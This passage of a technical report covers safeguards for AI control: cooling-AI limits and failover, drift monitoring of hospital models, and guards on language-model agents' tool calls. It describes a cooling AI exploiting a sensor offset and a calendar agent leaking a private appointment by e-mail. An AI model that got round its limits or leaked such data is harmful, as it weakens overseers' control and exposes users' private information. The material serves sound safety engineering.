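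Hazard analysis has to cover the fallback as thoroughly as the function it replaces. The method used for Have Leash can do this by treating "pull over" as a control action and asking how it could be unsafe. A short, illustrative analysis might look like this:

| Unsafe action | Example | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The car pulls over when it should not | A person is trapped underneath | After a collision, stay still unless separate evidence shows that the space around and under the car is clear |
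| The car does not pull over when it should | It has stopped on a railway crossing | Identify places where stopping is dangerous and call for help at once |
| The car pulls over too soon | A passenger is climbing out | Check the doors and seats before moving |
| The car keeps moving for too long | It is dragging something | Stop if the car meets unexpected resistance |

The requirements can conflict. A car on a railway crossing with someone trapped underneath can take no safe action itself, so people have to free the person and stop the trains. On an ordinary city street, staying still is the better default after hitting a person, because the car can't move safely without first checking that nobody is in the way, including underneath. A stationary car can still be hit from behind, so it must warn other drivers and call for help.

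## Setting operating limits for AI control of data-centre cooling

An AI that cools a data centre has an easier fallback than a driverless taxi, because the site already has a conventional controller that can run the cooling plant by fixed rules. In August 2018, Google and its AI company DeepMind announced that an AI was directly controlling the cooling in several Google data centres, with the conventional rules as a backup. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) lists eight safeguards for this system.

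An earlier system, introduced in 2016, only recommended actions, which the operators vetted and carried out by hand. The operators found this took too much effort and asked whether the AI could achieve similar savings on its own. With automation, operators no longer checked every action, so software had to do it instead.

### The path of one action

The AI runs in the cloud. Every five minutes, it receives readings from thousands of sensors, and its neural networks predict how different combinations of equipment settings would affect energy use and temperature. There are billions of possible combinations, and each one counts as an action. An action reaches the equipment only if it passes these steps:

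1. The AI estimates its confidence in the action and discards it if the confidence is low.
2. The AI checks the action against a list of safety limits that the data-centre operators have defined. Among the actions that pass, it chooses the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
3. The cloud system sends this action to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against its own limits.
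4. If the action passes, the local system adjusts the equipment.

Gamble and Gao do not explain how the AI estimates its confidence. The best guide is *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in which Luo, Paduraru and colleagues tested a related system with Trane, a supplier of building controls. Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, write that the core algorithm of Google's data-centre system is similar to theirs, although *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, for lack of a public primary source.

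The system trains ten neural networks that differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they receive the data. To account for uncertainty, it adds the standard deviation of their predictions for an action to the average and compares the sum with the limit. The more the predictions differ, the larger the required margin.

Suppose the cooling water must stay below 8°C, and the ten networks' predictions average 7.5°C for each of two actions. The standard deviation of the predictions is 0.3°C for the first action and 0.8°C for the second. Adding the standard deviation to the average gives 7.8°C for the first action, which passes, and 8.3°C for the second, which the system discards. This check does not catch errors that all ten networks share, which can occur because they learn from the same data.

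### The eight safeguards

Gamble and Gao describe most of the safeguards in a single line. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Safeguard | What it does | Problem it could address |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Discards actions in which the AI has low confidence | A heatwave unlike anything in the training data |
| Two-layer verification | Checks the chosen action in the cloud and again on site | A software fault that produces an extreme setting |
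| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud AI in contact with the equipment | A broken network connection |
| Continuous monitoring | Checks that AI control is not violating the safety limits | An action that seemed safe but lets the water get too warm |
| Automatic failover | Puts the system in a neutral state after a violation | A violation at night, before anyone has noticed |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover | A large gap between the AI's settings and the backup's |
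| Rules and heuristics | Run the plant when the AI is off | A long cloud outage |
| Human override | Lets operators overrule any action or leave AI mode at any time | Maintenance work that the AI has no data about |

Failover begins only after the AI has violated a limit, so the limit has to leave some room before harm occurs, as the thresholds in ASTM F3269 do. If servers are at risk when the water reaches 12°C, the limit has to be below 12°C.

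A smooth transfer from AI control protects the equipment but can delay the return to safe operation. At the sites that Luo and colleagues studied, a chiller, the machine that cools the water, could not switch on and off more than once every two hours. An abrupt return to the old settings might therefore break that limit while restoring another. Gamble and Gao do not say how long a transfer takes or what the neutral state is.

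### How independent the two checks are

The cloud and local systems check each action separately, each against its own limits. The local check can catch a fault in the cloud software or a message that was altered in transit. If each check misses one dangerous action in 100 and the misses are independent, both miss one in 10,000. But if a tenth of each check's misses come from a cause that makes both checks fail, both miss more than one in 1,000.

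Both lists of limits could fail from a common cause if the same operators write them, because a hazard the operators overlook will be missing from both.

Checks can also miss a fault when they all rely on the same sensor. At one of the sites in the 2022 paper, the temperature sensors inside the chillers read about 2°F higher than the master sensor on the shared supply pipe. The limit was 45°F (7.2°C), measured at the master sensor. The AI learned that it could set the chillers to 47°F and still get a master reading of 45°F. Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement, and it is one if the master sensor is correct. If the master sensor reads 2°F too low, the water is at 47°F, and checks that use the same reading will not detect the error.

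### What narrow limits cost

Gamble and Gao write that they kept the AI within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings in return for safety and reliability. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

Warmer cooling water saves energy but leaves less time to respond if a pump fails. For example, suppose the conventional rules keep the water at 7°C and each extra degree saves 2.5% of the cooling energy. Suppose also that servers are at risk when the water reaches 12°C, and that it warms by 0.5°C per minute after a pump fails.

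| Highest temperature the AI may choose | Largest saving | Time to 12°C after a pump failure |
|---|---|---|
| 8°C | 2.5% | 8 minutes |
| 10°C | 7.5% | 4 minutes |

With the 8°C limit, the AI will receive new readings within five minutes of the failure and have at least three minutes to respond. With the 10°C limit, the water may reach 12°C before the next readings arrive, so the local system has to respond by itself. Operators who want to widen the limits may need a faster guard first.

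Some limits reduce savings without making the plant safer. The AI surprised one of Google's operators by using winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. A limit based on the usual water temperature would have prevented this.

According to Gamble and Gao, the AI cut the energy used for cooling by 12% when it first took direct control and by around 30% nine months later. These are the company's own figures from 2018, measured against the sites' performance before AI control. Gamble and Gao attribute the larger savings to additional training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million, but they do not show how much of the increase in savings came from weather or changes to the equipment.

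Google (2016) reported savings of up to 40% in cooling energy for the earlier recommendation system. The 40% figure is a maximum and the 30% figure is an average, so the difference between them does not measure the savings lost to the narrow limits. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that researchers criticised the 40% claim because it lacked peer review and others could not reproduce it.

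### Writing limits for two other buildings

Luo and colleagues explain in much more detail how engineers set such limits. They tested their AI on the cooling plants at a university and a commercial complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The AI controlled 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running, and had to stay within 83 limits.

Of the 83 limits, 59 applied to the settings. Software can guarantee that these are met by discarding any action that would break them. The other 24 applied to the results of the settings, such as the water temperature over the next 15 minutes. The AI can stay within these only as far as its neural networks predict the results correctly.

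An early version of the model would have been useless as a guard because it would have predicted much the same temperature for a dangerous action as for a safe one. The conventional controller had kept many settings the same throughout the historical data, so the model could predict energy use and temperatures with low average error without using those settings. The team found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected. They fixed it partly by choosing the model's inputs more carefully and training only on data from periods when the AI was in control and had tried more varied settings.

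The limits were hard to write down because facility managers, who could easily recognise a violation, had never had to list every limit in mathematical form. Some of the limits they wrote conflicted and left the AI with no permitted action, so it returned control to the conventional rules. Others were so tight that the conventional controller violated them too. The team also found that the conventional controller sometimes took actions the AI would have chosen if the limits had allowed it, and worked with Trane to relax these limits.

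The AI could take control only after an operator at the site flipped a switch. It lost control automatically if it violated a limit by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. The AI team or Trane could also switch it off, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before the AI could resume.

Over three months at each site, the AI used about 9% less energy than the conventional controller at one site and 13% less at the other. This comparison is stronger than Google's from 2018 because the two controllers alternated daily, and the team excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The AI broke the limits on results about as often as the conventional controller did. Luo and colleagues do not report how often the AI had to hand back control.

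### A separate protective system

Chemical plants and refineries usually have one system that runs the process and another that shuts it down if a measurement becomes dangerous. E2G's *Engineering 101*, a guide from an engineering consultancy, explains that the second system exists because the first can fail. If the two share sensors, computers or valves, a single fault can disable both. The 61508 Association (2023), a functional-safety industry group, adds that independence is harder to demonstrate when the control and shutdown programs run in the same controller.

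Google's local control system does not clearly provide this separation. It checks the AI's actions and also appears to run the plant when the AI is off, so if it crashes, the second check and the fallback could both fail. A thermostat with its own sensor and wiring could still start backup cooling or shut down the servers. Google's data centres may well have such protection, but Gamble and Gao do not mention any.

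The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers the use of conventional technology to keep AI-controlled equipment safe. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report proposes a scale for how closely an AI is connected to a safety function. At level D, the two are separate enough that the AI cannot affect the safety function. At level C, the AI is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the protective system has to act. A cooling AI could have this effect by running the plant closer to its limits.

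Level C covers only systems that learn during development, while level D also allows learning in operation. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day, so their system seems to need the stricter separation of level D. In return, engineers at level D can apply the methods of existing safety standards, whatever kind of AI they use.

TR 5469 describes both main elements of Google's design, a conventional backup and a supervisor that keeps the AI within limits. It cautions that overly simple limits can make the AI behave like the limiter, which cancels the benefit of using AI. It also explains that limits on commands are usually not enough when a system responds slowly. Water can keep warming after the controller has sent the right command. One solution is a mathematical safety filter like the neural autopilot's. Luo and colleagues instead predict the temperature with neural networks,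 so this part of their guard is not conventional technology.

TR 5469 offers guidance and imposes no mandatory requirements, according to Nemko's *ISO/IEC TR 5469*. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, the guidance will still cover conventional safety functions for systems that use AI. The Serbian standards institute's page *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3* shows that comments on the draft examples closed in April 2026. The finished series does not appear to be out yet.

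### Newer deployments and missing figures

AI control has since reached other data centres. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues that reported energy savings of 14–21% in a working data centre from an AI trained on recorded data. The Japanese companies NTT Data and Daikin scheduled a trial of AI cooling control to begin in July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*. But *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes the use of deep reinforcement learning in large working data centres as still at an early stage. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) adds that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what other operators can achieve.

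Research since 2018 supports placing safeguards outside the learned component. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a controller that learned by imitation and then had its actions corrected by a separate step. It violated temperature limits far less often than a controller that learned safety only through its training rewards, and it still saved substantial power.

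Google has published savings, but there appear to be no public figures on how its safeguards performed, including how often the local system rejected an action, failover occurred or operators overrode the AI. Electronics Cooling's *DCIM and DeepMind take 2 AI to control Googles data center cooling* (2018) noted that much of the company's data remained unpublished. A system that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year at each site, so even a rejection rate of one in 10,000 would mean about ten rejections per site each year.

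Frequent rejections by the local system would show that dangerous actions were getting past the cloud check, or that the local limits were too tight. No rejections could mean that the AI's actions were safe or that the local limits were too loose. Engineers could find out which by sending the local system deliberately unsafe commands while it is disconnected from the equipment. *LC-Opt* (2025) also recommends running the AI in "shadow mode" before live use. The AI receives real sensor data and chooses actions, but the system records them without carrying them out. Operators could then count how many of these actions their limits would have blocked and check whether each one was dangerous.

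## Detecting changed patient data in hospital prediction models

In April 2020, the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a model that warned staff about possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the decision to false alerts during the first wave of COVID-19. The model, made by the medical-records company Epic Systems, predated the pandemic. Fever had been a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, but many of the new patients had a fever because of the virus. This is an example of what engineers call drift, a change over time in the data a deployed model receives or in how those data relate to the right answer.

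The hospital paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said they were getting too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before that case to 21% three weeks after it. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35%.

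The fall in patient numbers explains part of the higher percentage. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If only patients without alerts had stayed away, the original 953 alerts would have come from 14% of those who remained. The rest of the rise came from additional alerts. Wong and colleagues did not check how many alerts were correct, so their figures show that the workload grew but not that the model became less accurate. They point out that even correct alerts can be disruptive when resources are short.

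Other drift is much harder to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes an intensive-care sepsis model trained on data from 2008–2010. For every 100 patients admitted in 2017–2019, about 11 of whom had sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than it originally did. A nurse who sees a few of these patients each week would probably not notice the difference.

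### Why accuracy figures arrive late

Hospitals often have to wait weeks to check a model's predictions, whereas operators could compare the cooling AI's predictions with the real water temperature within minutes. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within the next two weeks. A hospital can confirm that a patient survived this period only after it ends, and staff then need time to record the outcome.

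Suppose a hospital reviews its model's accuracy at the end of each month, and patient outcomes take two weeks to record. If a fault begins on 1 March, the hospital won't review complete figures for March until the end of April. By then, the model will have been assessing patients for two months since the fault began.

For X-rays, the cost of having experts label the images may be the obstacle. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) add in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* that software can extract labels from radiologists' reports, but drift may affect this software too. Treatment also distorts the outcomes. If an alert prompts a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never deteriorates, the alert may look like a false alarm in the record.

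Hospitals therefore also check the model's inputs, which are available immediately. SMIRK's guard checked images one at a time, but a drift check compares groups of patients, because the mix of patients can change even when each one looks ordinary.

### From missing values to accuracy

The simplest checks establish whether each value is present, in the right format and within a possible range. A body temperature of 98.6 is normal in Fahrenheit but impossible in Celsius, so a range check would catch a change of units. A count of missing values can reveal a broken connection to the laboratory, which might otherwise go unnoticed because many models fill gaps automatically. Subasri and colleagues' model, for example, carries forward a patient's last known result.

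A variable's meaning can change even when its values remain valid. Finlayson and colleagues warn that a routine update to a hospital's records system can change a variable's definition. A more sensitive laboratory test can also change what a detectable result means. The next check therefore compares each variable's distribution with its usual one, using measures such as the average age or the share of patients with a fever.

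Checking variables separately can miss a change in how they combine. Suppose 20% of patients have a fever and 20% have low blood oxygen, before and during an epidemic. If the share with both symptoms rises from 5% to 15%, neither separate check will detect the change. A test on the whole input can, because it compares all the variables together. Another option is to compare the model's outputs, such as the share of patients it rates as high-risk.

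Once patients' outcomes are known, the hospital can measure the model's accuracy directly. It needs to know whether the model still ranks sicker patients above healthier ones and whether its probabilities are right, which is called calibration. In a calibrated model, about ten of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% should have the outcome. A model can lose calibration while still ranking patients correctly.

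### How many patients a check needs

Suppose 20% of patients normally have a fever, but 26% of the latest group do. Even if nothing has changed, the share will vary by chance from group to group. The typical size of this variation, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the usual share and n is the number of patients in the group.

| Patients | Standard error | Size of the rise from 20% to 26% |
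|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 percentage points | 1.5 standard errors |
| 300 | 2.3 percentage points | 2.6 standard errors |
| 1,000 | 1.3 percentage points | 4.7 standard errors |

A common rule is to raise an alarm when the difference reaches about two standard errors. With 100 patients, a difference this large would occur by chance about 13% of the time, so it is weak evidence of drift. With 1,000 patients, it would be very unlikely to occur by chance. If the true share has risen to 26%, the hospital needs about 370 patients for an 80% chance of an alarm. A hospital with 100 admissions a day reaches that number in four days, but a ward with ten a day needs more than a month.

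Checking many variables requires a stricter threshold. Subasri and colleagues' basic model has 91 inputs. If each check had a 5% chance of a false alarm, four or five inputs would trigger false alarms in each round, on average. The threshold must rise to about 3.5 standard errors to keep the chance of any false alarm in a round to about 5%. The change in the example exceeds that threshold with 1,000 patients but not with 300.

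In very large groups, by contrast, a change can be statistically significant but too small to matter. With 100,000 patients, a rise from 20% to 20.5% is almost four standard errors, even though it may not affect anyone's care.

### When the disease changes but the inputs do not

Input checks can detect a change in the patients but may miss a change in how symptoms relate to disease. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a fever, and 60 of these have bacterial sepsis. Later, 200 of 1,000 patients again have a fever, but a virus is now causing many of the fevers and only 30 of these patients have sepsis. If the other inputs are also unchanged, the model will still predict 60 cases of sepsis, twice the true number. Checking the model's outputs doesn't help, because it calculates them from the same inputs. The hospital can find the error only by comparing the predictions with how many patients actually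 had sepsis.

The inputs can also change while the relationship between fever and sepsis stays the same. If the number of patients with a fever rises to 300 and 90 of them have sepsis, a model that assigns these patients a 30% risk is still right on average, although a drift check would raise an alarm. Finlayson and colleagues describe a case at Michigan in which both the patients and the link between fever and sepsis changed.

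### The chest X-ray experiments

Kore and colleagues tested drift checks on 239,235 chest X-rays taken from 2016 to 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. The model looked for 14 findings, such as pneumonia, and the researchers had adapted it to the hospitals using 10,000 images from early 2016.

They compared three checks that need no labels. The first uses an autoencoder to reduce each image to 512 numbers, the second uses the model's 14 outputs, and the third combines both. Each check measures how much a newer group of images differs from an older group. It then pools the images and splits them at random many times. The check raises an alarm if fewer than 5% of the random splits produce a difference as large as the real one.

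For the pandemic, the researchers compared groups of 500 images from separate periods, usually of 30 days each. The combined check detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. The model's average AUROC, which measures how well it ranks images with a finding above those without, barely changed. The model had not learned to detect COVID-19, so a stable score does not mean it could recognise the disease.

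Kore and colleagues also created artificial drift by replacing part of a group of 4,000 images with images from one kind of patient. The combined check detected the change when they replaced 5% of the group with patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients aged 65 and over they had to replace 30%. Replacing 5% raised the share of young adults from 6% to about 11%, while replacing 30% raised the share of older patients from 62% to about 73%. The difference in starting shares may explain some of the gap, but outpatients required a larger replacement than inpatients even though they were less common. The researchers warn that such checks may protect some groups of patients better than others.

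When the researchers added male patients to a group of 4,000, the combined check raised an alarm only after they had replaced 40% of the group. With 500 images, it never raised one. Counting the sex recorded for each patient would have been much simpler and more sensitive. If half of the patients were originally men, replacing 40% of the group would raise their share to 70%, which is a change of four standard errors with only 100 patients. Image checks are therefore most useful for changes that the records do not capture.

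Average scores can also hide changes in the scores for individual findings. When the researchers changed the share of patients from each hospital site, the averages changed by less than 3%, but scores for some findings changed more. All the data came from one hospital system, and the researchers kept only images from the ten most common devices. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a hospital buys a new scanner.

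### Whether an alarm means harm

Kore and colleagues recommend treating a drift alarm as a reason to measure accuracy again, not as proof that the model has become worse. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) strongly support this caution in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*. They altered the internal numbers of two chest X-ray models in ways that the final layer ignores, so the outputs stayed the same. A check on the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, and a check on the outputs raised none.

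They then applied 30 image changes, including blur, noise and rotation. The internal check raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output check in 52%. Output measures were better at predicting errors in the models' probabilities, but an internal measure best predicted some other losses in accuracy. Neither kind of measure can replace labelled data. On the original images, both models performed below the minimum the researchers had set before the experiment, so the results may not apply to a good clinical model.

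A drift alarm can also indicate that a model's accuracy figures are out of date. Suppose 10% of a model's alerts are wrong for men and 20% for women, and a hospital estimates the overall rate by checking 90 alerts for men and ten for women each month. This gives 11%, which is correct if 90% of all alerts are for men. If the proportions later reverse, the true rate rises to 19%, but the monthly sample still gives 11%. The hospital has to change its sample to match the new proportions.

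### Monitoring in working hospitals

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that Stanford Health Care uses to check whether its AI software runs without errors, remains accurate and still benefits patients and clinicians. Each AI system has a plan that specifies what to measure, when to review the results, who must act on them and how. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that this may cost too much for hospitals with limited resources.

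*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, a systematic review, reports that only 58.1% of US hospitals in a national sample monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those had no continuous drift detection.

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested monitoring for two commercial X-ray products at two UK National Health Service (NHS) trusts. They ran stored X-rays through the products to simulate real use. One check flagged unusual images, most of which had quality problems that staff could correct.

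Another check used a running total called a CUSUM to track how often each product reported a finding. Suppose a product should report a finding in 20% of patients, and the hospital wants to know if the odds have doubled, which would raise the share to 33%. Each positive result adds 0.51 to the total, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the higher rate to the usual one. Each negative result subtracts 0.18, because negative results are less likely if the odds have doubled. At the usual rate, the total tends to fall, and the standard method resets it to zero whenever it becomes negative. At the higher rate, it rises by an average of about 0.05 per patient until it crosses the alarm threshold. Small deviations can add up to an alarm this way, and the hospital doesn't have to group patients by month. Luis and colleagues also adjusted the expected rate for each patient's age and sex.

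The reported findings were mostly stable. However, the researchers did not introduce known drift, so the trial cannot show how reliably the checks would detect it. They also lost one trust's input and output results because the system kept raw data for only 30 days and they tried to extract it too late. Hospitals that want to investigate slow drift need to keep such records longer.

The third check tracked how often clinicians agreed with the AI over ten sessions in three months. Agreement stayed stable at one trust and rose at the other. Luis and colleagues interpret the rise as a possible sign that clinicians were becoming too reliant on the AI, but the clinicians might instead have learned when to trust it. The trial did not measure the products' accuracy, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

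*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors an AI's detection of brain bleeds on individual scans and warns radiologists when confidence in the detection is low.

If an AI reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, the hospital loses the radiologist's corrections. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection. They would need to re-read many images if errors are rare. If they found no errors in 300 images, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 images with no errors.

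### What to do after an alarm

A hospital first has to find the cause. If an update has mislabelled a variable, correcting the data may be enough, and retraining the model on the faulty data could make things worse. Otherwise, the hospital has four main options:

| Action | When it can help | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the output | The predictions may be misleading staff | Staff lose correct warnings too |
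| Revert to an earlier version | The problem began with a model update | The older version may suit current patients even less |
| Recalibrate | The ranking is still good but the probabilities are wrong | One correction may not suit every group |
| Retrain | The relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed | The new model may learn from too few or misleading cases |

Michigan withheld the output, so staff went back to ordinary care without the alerts. That is safe only if staff have not come to depend on the alerts. The loss may have been small in this case. Wong and colleagues wrote in 2021 that sepsis warning systems had not been shown to reliably improve patients' outcomes.

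Recalibration changes the probabilities but keeps patients in the same order of risk. If a model predicts an average risk of 30% for a group and the true rate is 15%, the hospital can multiply each patient's predicted odds by about 0.41. A predicted risk of 50% then becomes 29%. In the fever example, this would correct the predictions for patients with a fever. If the hospital applied the same correction to everyone, it would underestimate the risk for patients without a fever, for whom nothing had changed.

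Subasri and colleagues simulated retraining with data from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Retraining when a check detected drift worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. It worked best with the previous 60 days of data and drift tests on 1,000 hospital stays. Training for too long made the model lose earlier patterns and fit the recent data too closely.

The researchers report that retraining improved the AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with leaving the model unchanged. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model must have scored 0.56 or less, close to guessing. Such a large gain needs confirmation in another study, preferably one that follows new patients.

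Retraining can also create a feedback loop. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and doctors prevent this in 20 of those 40. In the records, only 20% of the flagged patients deteriorate. A model retrained on these records may predict a lower risk for similar patients and stop flagging some who need treatment. The hospital therefore has to record what doctors did after each alert and test the retrained model before relying on it.

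### Rules in the United States and the European Union

The Michigan hospital chose to stop the alerts itself, but regulators place most duties on manufacturers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has mainly encouraged monitoring through non-binding guidance. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* reports that, under the agency's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance after a device goes on sale. The draft does not appear to have become final.

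The FDA can also approve certain changes in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a manufacturer with a "predetermined change control plan" can make the planned changes without a new application, provided the device remains safe and effective. The FDA published final guidance on these plans in August 2025. A plan could cover retraining for new patients, but not a change that nobody anticipated.

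In autumn 2025, the FDA asked for advice, due by 1 December, on measuring how AI devices perform in practice, including what should trigger a response (Law, 2025). RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that companies wanted to rely on existing quality rules, such as those on complaints. Complaints can reveal a sudden flood of alerts but are unlikely to reveal one extra missed case per 100 patients. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* says that new FDA frameworks for evaluating real-world performance are still to come, and that the FDA has relaxed oversight of tools whose recommendations clinicians can review independently.

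The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, to monitor them in use according to a written plan. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended the Act and postponed some of its deadlines. The main dates for medical devices and their monitoring are now:

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| The European Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans | By 2 September 2027 |
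| The classification and main requirements for high-risk AI in medical devices apply | From 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply | By 2 August 2030 |

The regulation did not postpone the part of the Act that contains the duty to monitor. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* (2026) concludes that this duty has applied to medical devices since 2 August 2026. The duty probably has limited practical effect for now, because the rules that classify these devices as high-risk and set their main requirements do not apply until 2028.

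Devices already on the market before August 2028 will remain exempt unless their design changes significantly, and manufacturers can sell new units of these devices under the exemption. If retraining counts as a significant change, a manufacturer might avoid updating a model that has drifted, because the update would bring the device under the full requirements.

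## Restricting what language-model agents may do

A language-model agent acts on its own output, whereas the sepsis model only issued alerts, which a hospital could withhold. The agent receives a request in ordinary language, plans a step, calls a software tool such as a calendar or a payment service, reads the result and plans the next step. A guard usually sits between the model and its tools, where it can check each proposed call before the tool runs.

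### Why agents are harder to bound

The neural autopilot had four kinds of command and the cooling AI had 12 settings, but an agent that can send e-mail can send any text to any address. Whether a particular message is safe depends on the circumstances. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers, points out that goals such as "use tools safely" are only partly specified and depend on context. It adds that failures often arise from the way an agent's planning, memory, tools and users interact, so engineers cannot rely on testing each part separately.

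Physics determined which states were safe for the autopilot, but no equation determines what an agent may safely do. Whether it may pay a refund, for example, depends on the company's policy, what the customer bought and what the customer agreed to. There is also often no gradual warning before an agent causes harm. The distance between a car and the lorry ahead shrinks steadily before a crash, but a file is intact until the agent makes the call that deletes it.

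Some effects are also permanent. An agent cannot take back an e-mail that someone has read, so the guard has to allow or block a tool call before it runs. It usually has time, because most office tasks can wait a few seconds, or even until a person answers a question. Doing nothing is often a safe fallback, but an agent stopped halfway through a task may have cancelled a customer's flight without booking the replacement.

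### From a hazard to a rule

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA, the hazard analysis used for Have Leash, to an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent has three tools, which list events, change an event and send an e-mail. In the paper's example, the user adds a private medical appointment at noon, which clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 pm, and the user agrees. The agent then reveals the appointment when it e-mails colleagues about the change, even though nobody attacked it and every tool worked as designed.

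Doshi and colleagues derive the losses from what the affected people value, and they restate each resulting requirement as a rule that software can check:

| Step | First chain | Second chain |
|---|---|---|
| Person affected | The user | Other people at the meeting |
| Value | Privacy | Timely communication |
| Loss | Private information leaks | People learn of a change too late |
| Requirement | E-mails about an event contain only its essential details, unless the user authorises more | The agent promptly tells everyone attending about each change |
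| Checkable rule | No e-mail may contain data that are private to its recipient | Each change to an event must be followed directly by one e-mail to every attendee |

The first rule limits where data may flow, and the second limits the order of tool calls. The guard can check the first only if private data are identified. Doshi and colleagues therefore propose that every tool label its data and functions. Agents often connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that currently makes such labels optional. The proposal would require at least three labels, stating what the tool can do (such as read or write), whether its data are confidential, and whether its output is trustworthy.

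In the example, the calendar returns the medical appointment with the label "private". Anything the model derives from private data inherits the label, so an e-mail that mentions the appointment is private too. The e-mail tool is labelled as writing to the outside world. Bob is not attending the appointment, so the guard blocks the e-mail. If the label were "unsure", the guard would ask the user.

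The proposal sorts actions into four groups:

- The guard always blocks some flows, such as private data going into an e-mail.
- It requires others, such as the notice to attendees after a change.
- It allows some without asking, such as the first notice to each attendee.
- It asks the user about the rest, such as whether an e-mail may include a private detail.

Taken literally, the inheritance rule would block even an e-mail that says only "The meeting is now at 3 pm". The agent chose 3 pm because of the medical appointment, so the new time is derived from private data. A language model processes everything in its context together, so it is hard to establish which data influenced a particular sentence. Doshi and colleagues suggest removing unrelated events from the context before the model writes the e-mail, or allowing e-mails that follow an approved template.

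Blocking alone also cannot enforce the second rule. If the guard blocks the e-mail after the agent has moved the meeting, it protects the privacy of Bob's colleague, but Bob isn't told of the change and goes to the meeting at noon. The guard can refuse all other calls until the agent sends a notice, but it can't make the model write an acceptable one. A template filled in by ordinary software would satisfy both rules.

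Doshi and colleagues have built only a mathematical model of this design, in a language called Alloy. Alloy's analyser searches every possible run of the model up to a set length. Without the rules, it quickly found runs in which private data reached an outside e-mail. With the rules and confirmation steps, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule an event and e-mail the participants. The required labels and the software to intercept real tool calls remain proposals. Labels from a company's own tools may be trustworthy, but an outside supplier could label its data wrongly, and the guard would then enforce the rules using the wrong labels.

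### AgentSpec: trigger, condition and response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, provide a working language for rules on agents. Each rule names an event that triggers it, one or more conditions to check, and a response. Their introductory example concerns an agent that can transfer money:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
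end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Before every transfer, the guard checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. A transfer to the user's son Bob goes through without interruption, but one to a new colleague called Bob needs approval. The guard can instead stop the task, carry out a predefined action, or have the model reconsider its plan.

The rule is easy to read, but it relies on a separate function to identify family members. If that function compared only first names, both Bobs would pass.

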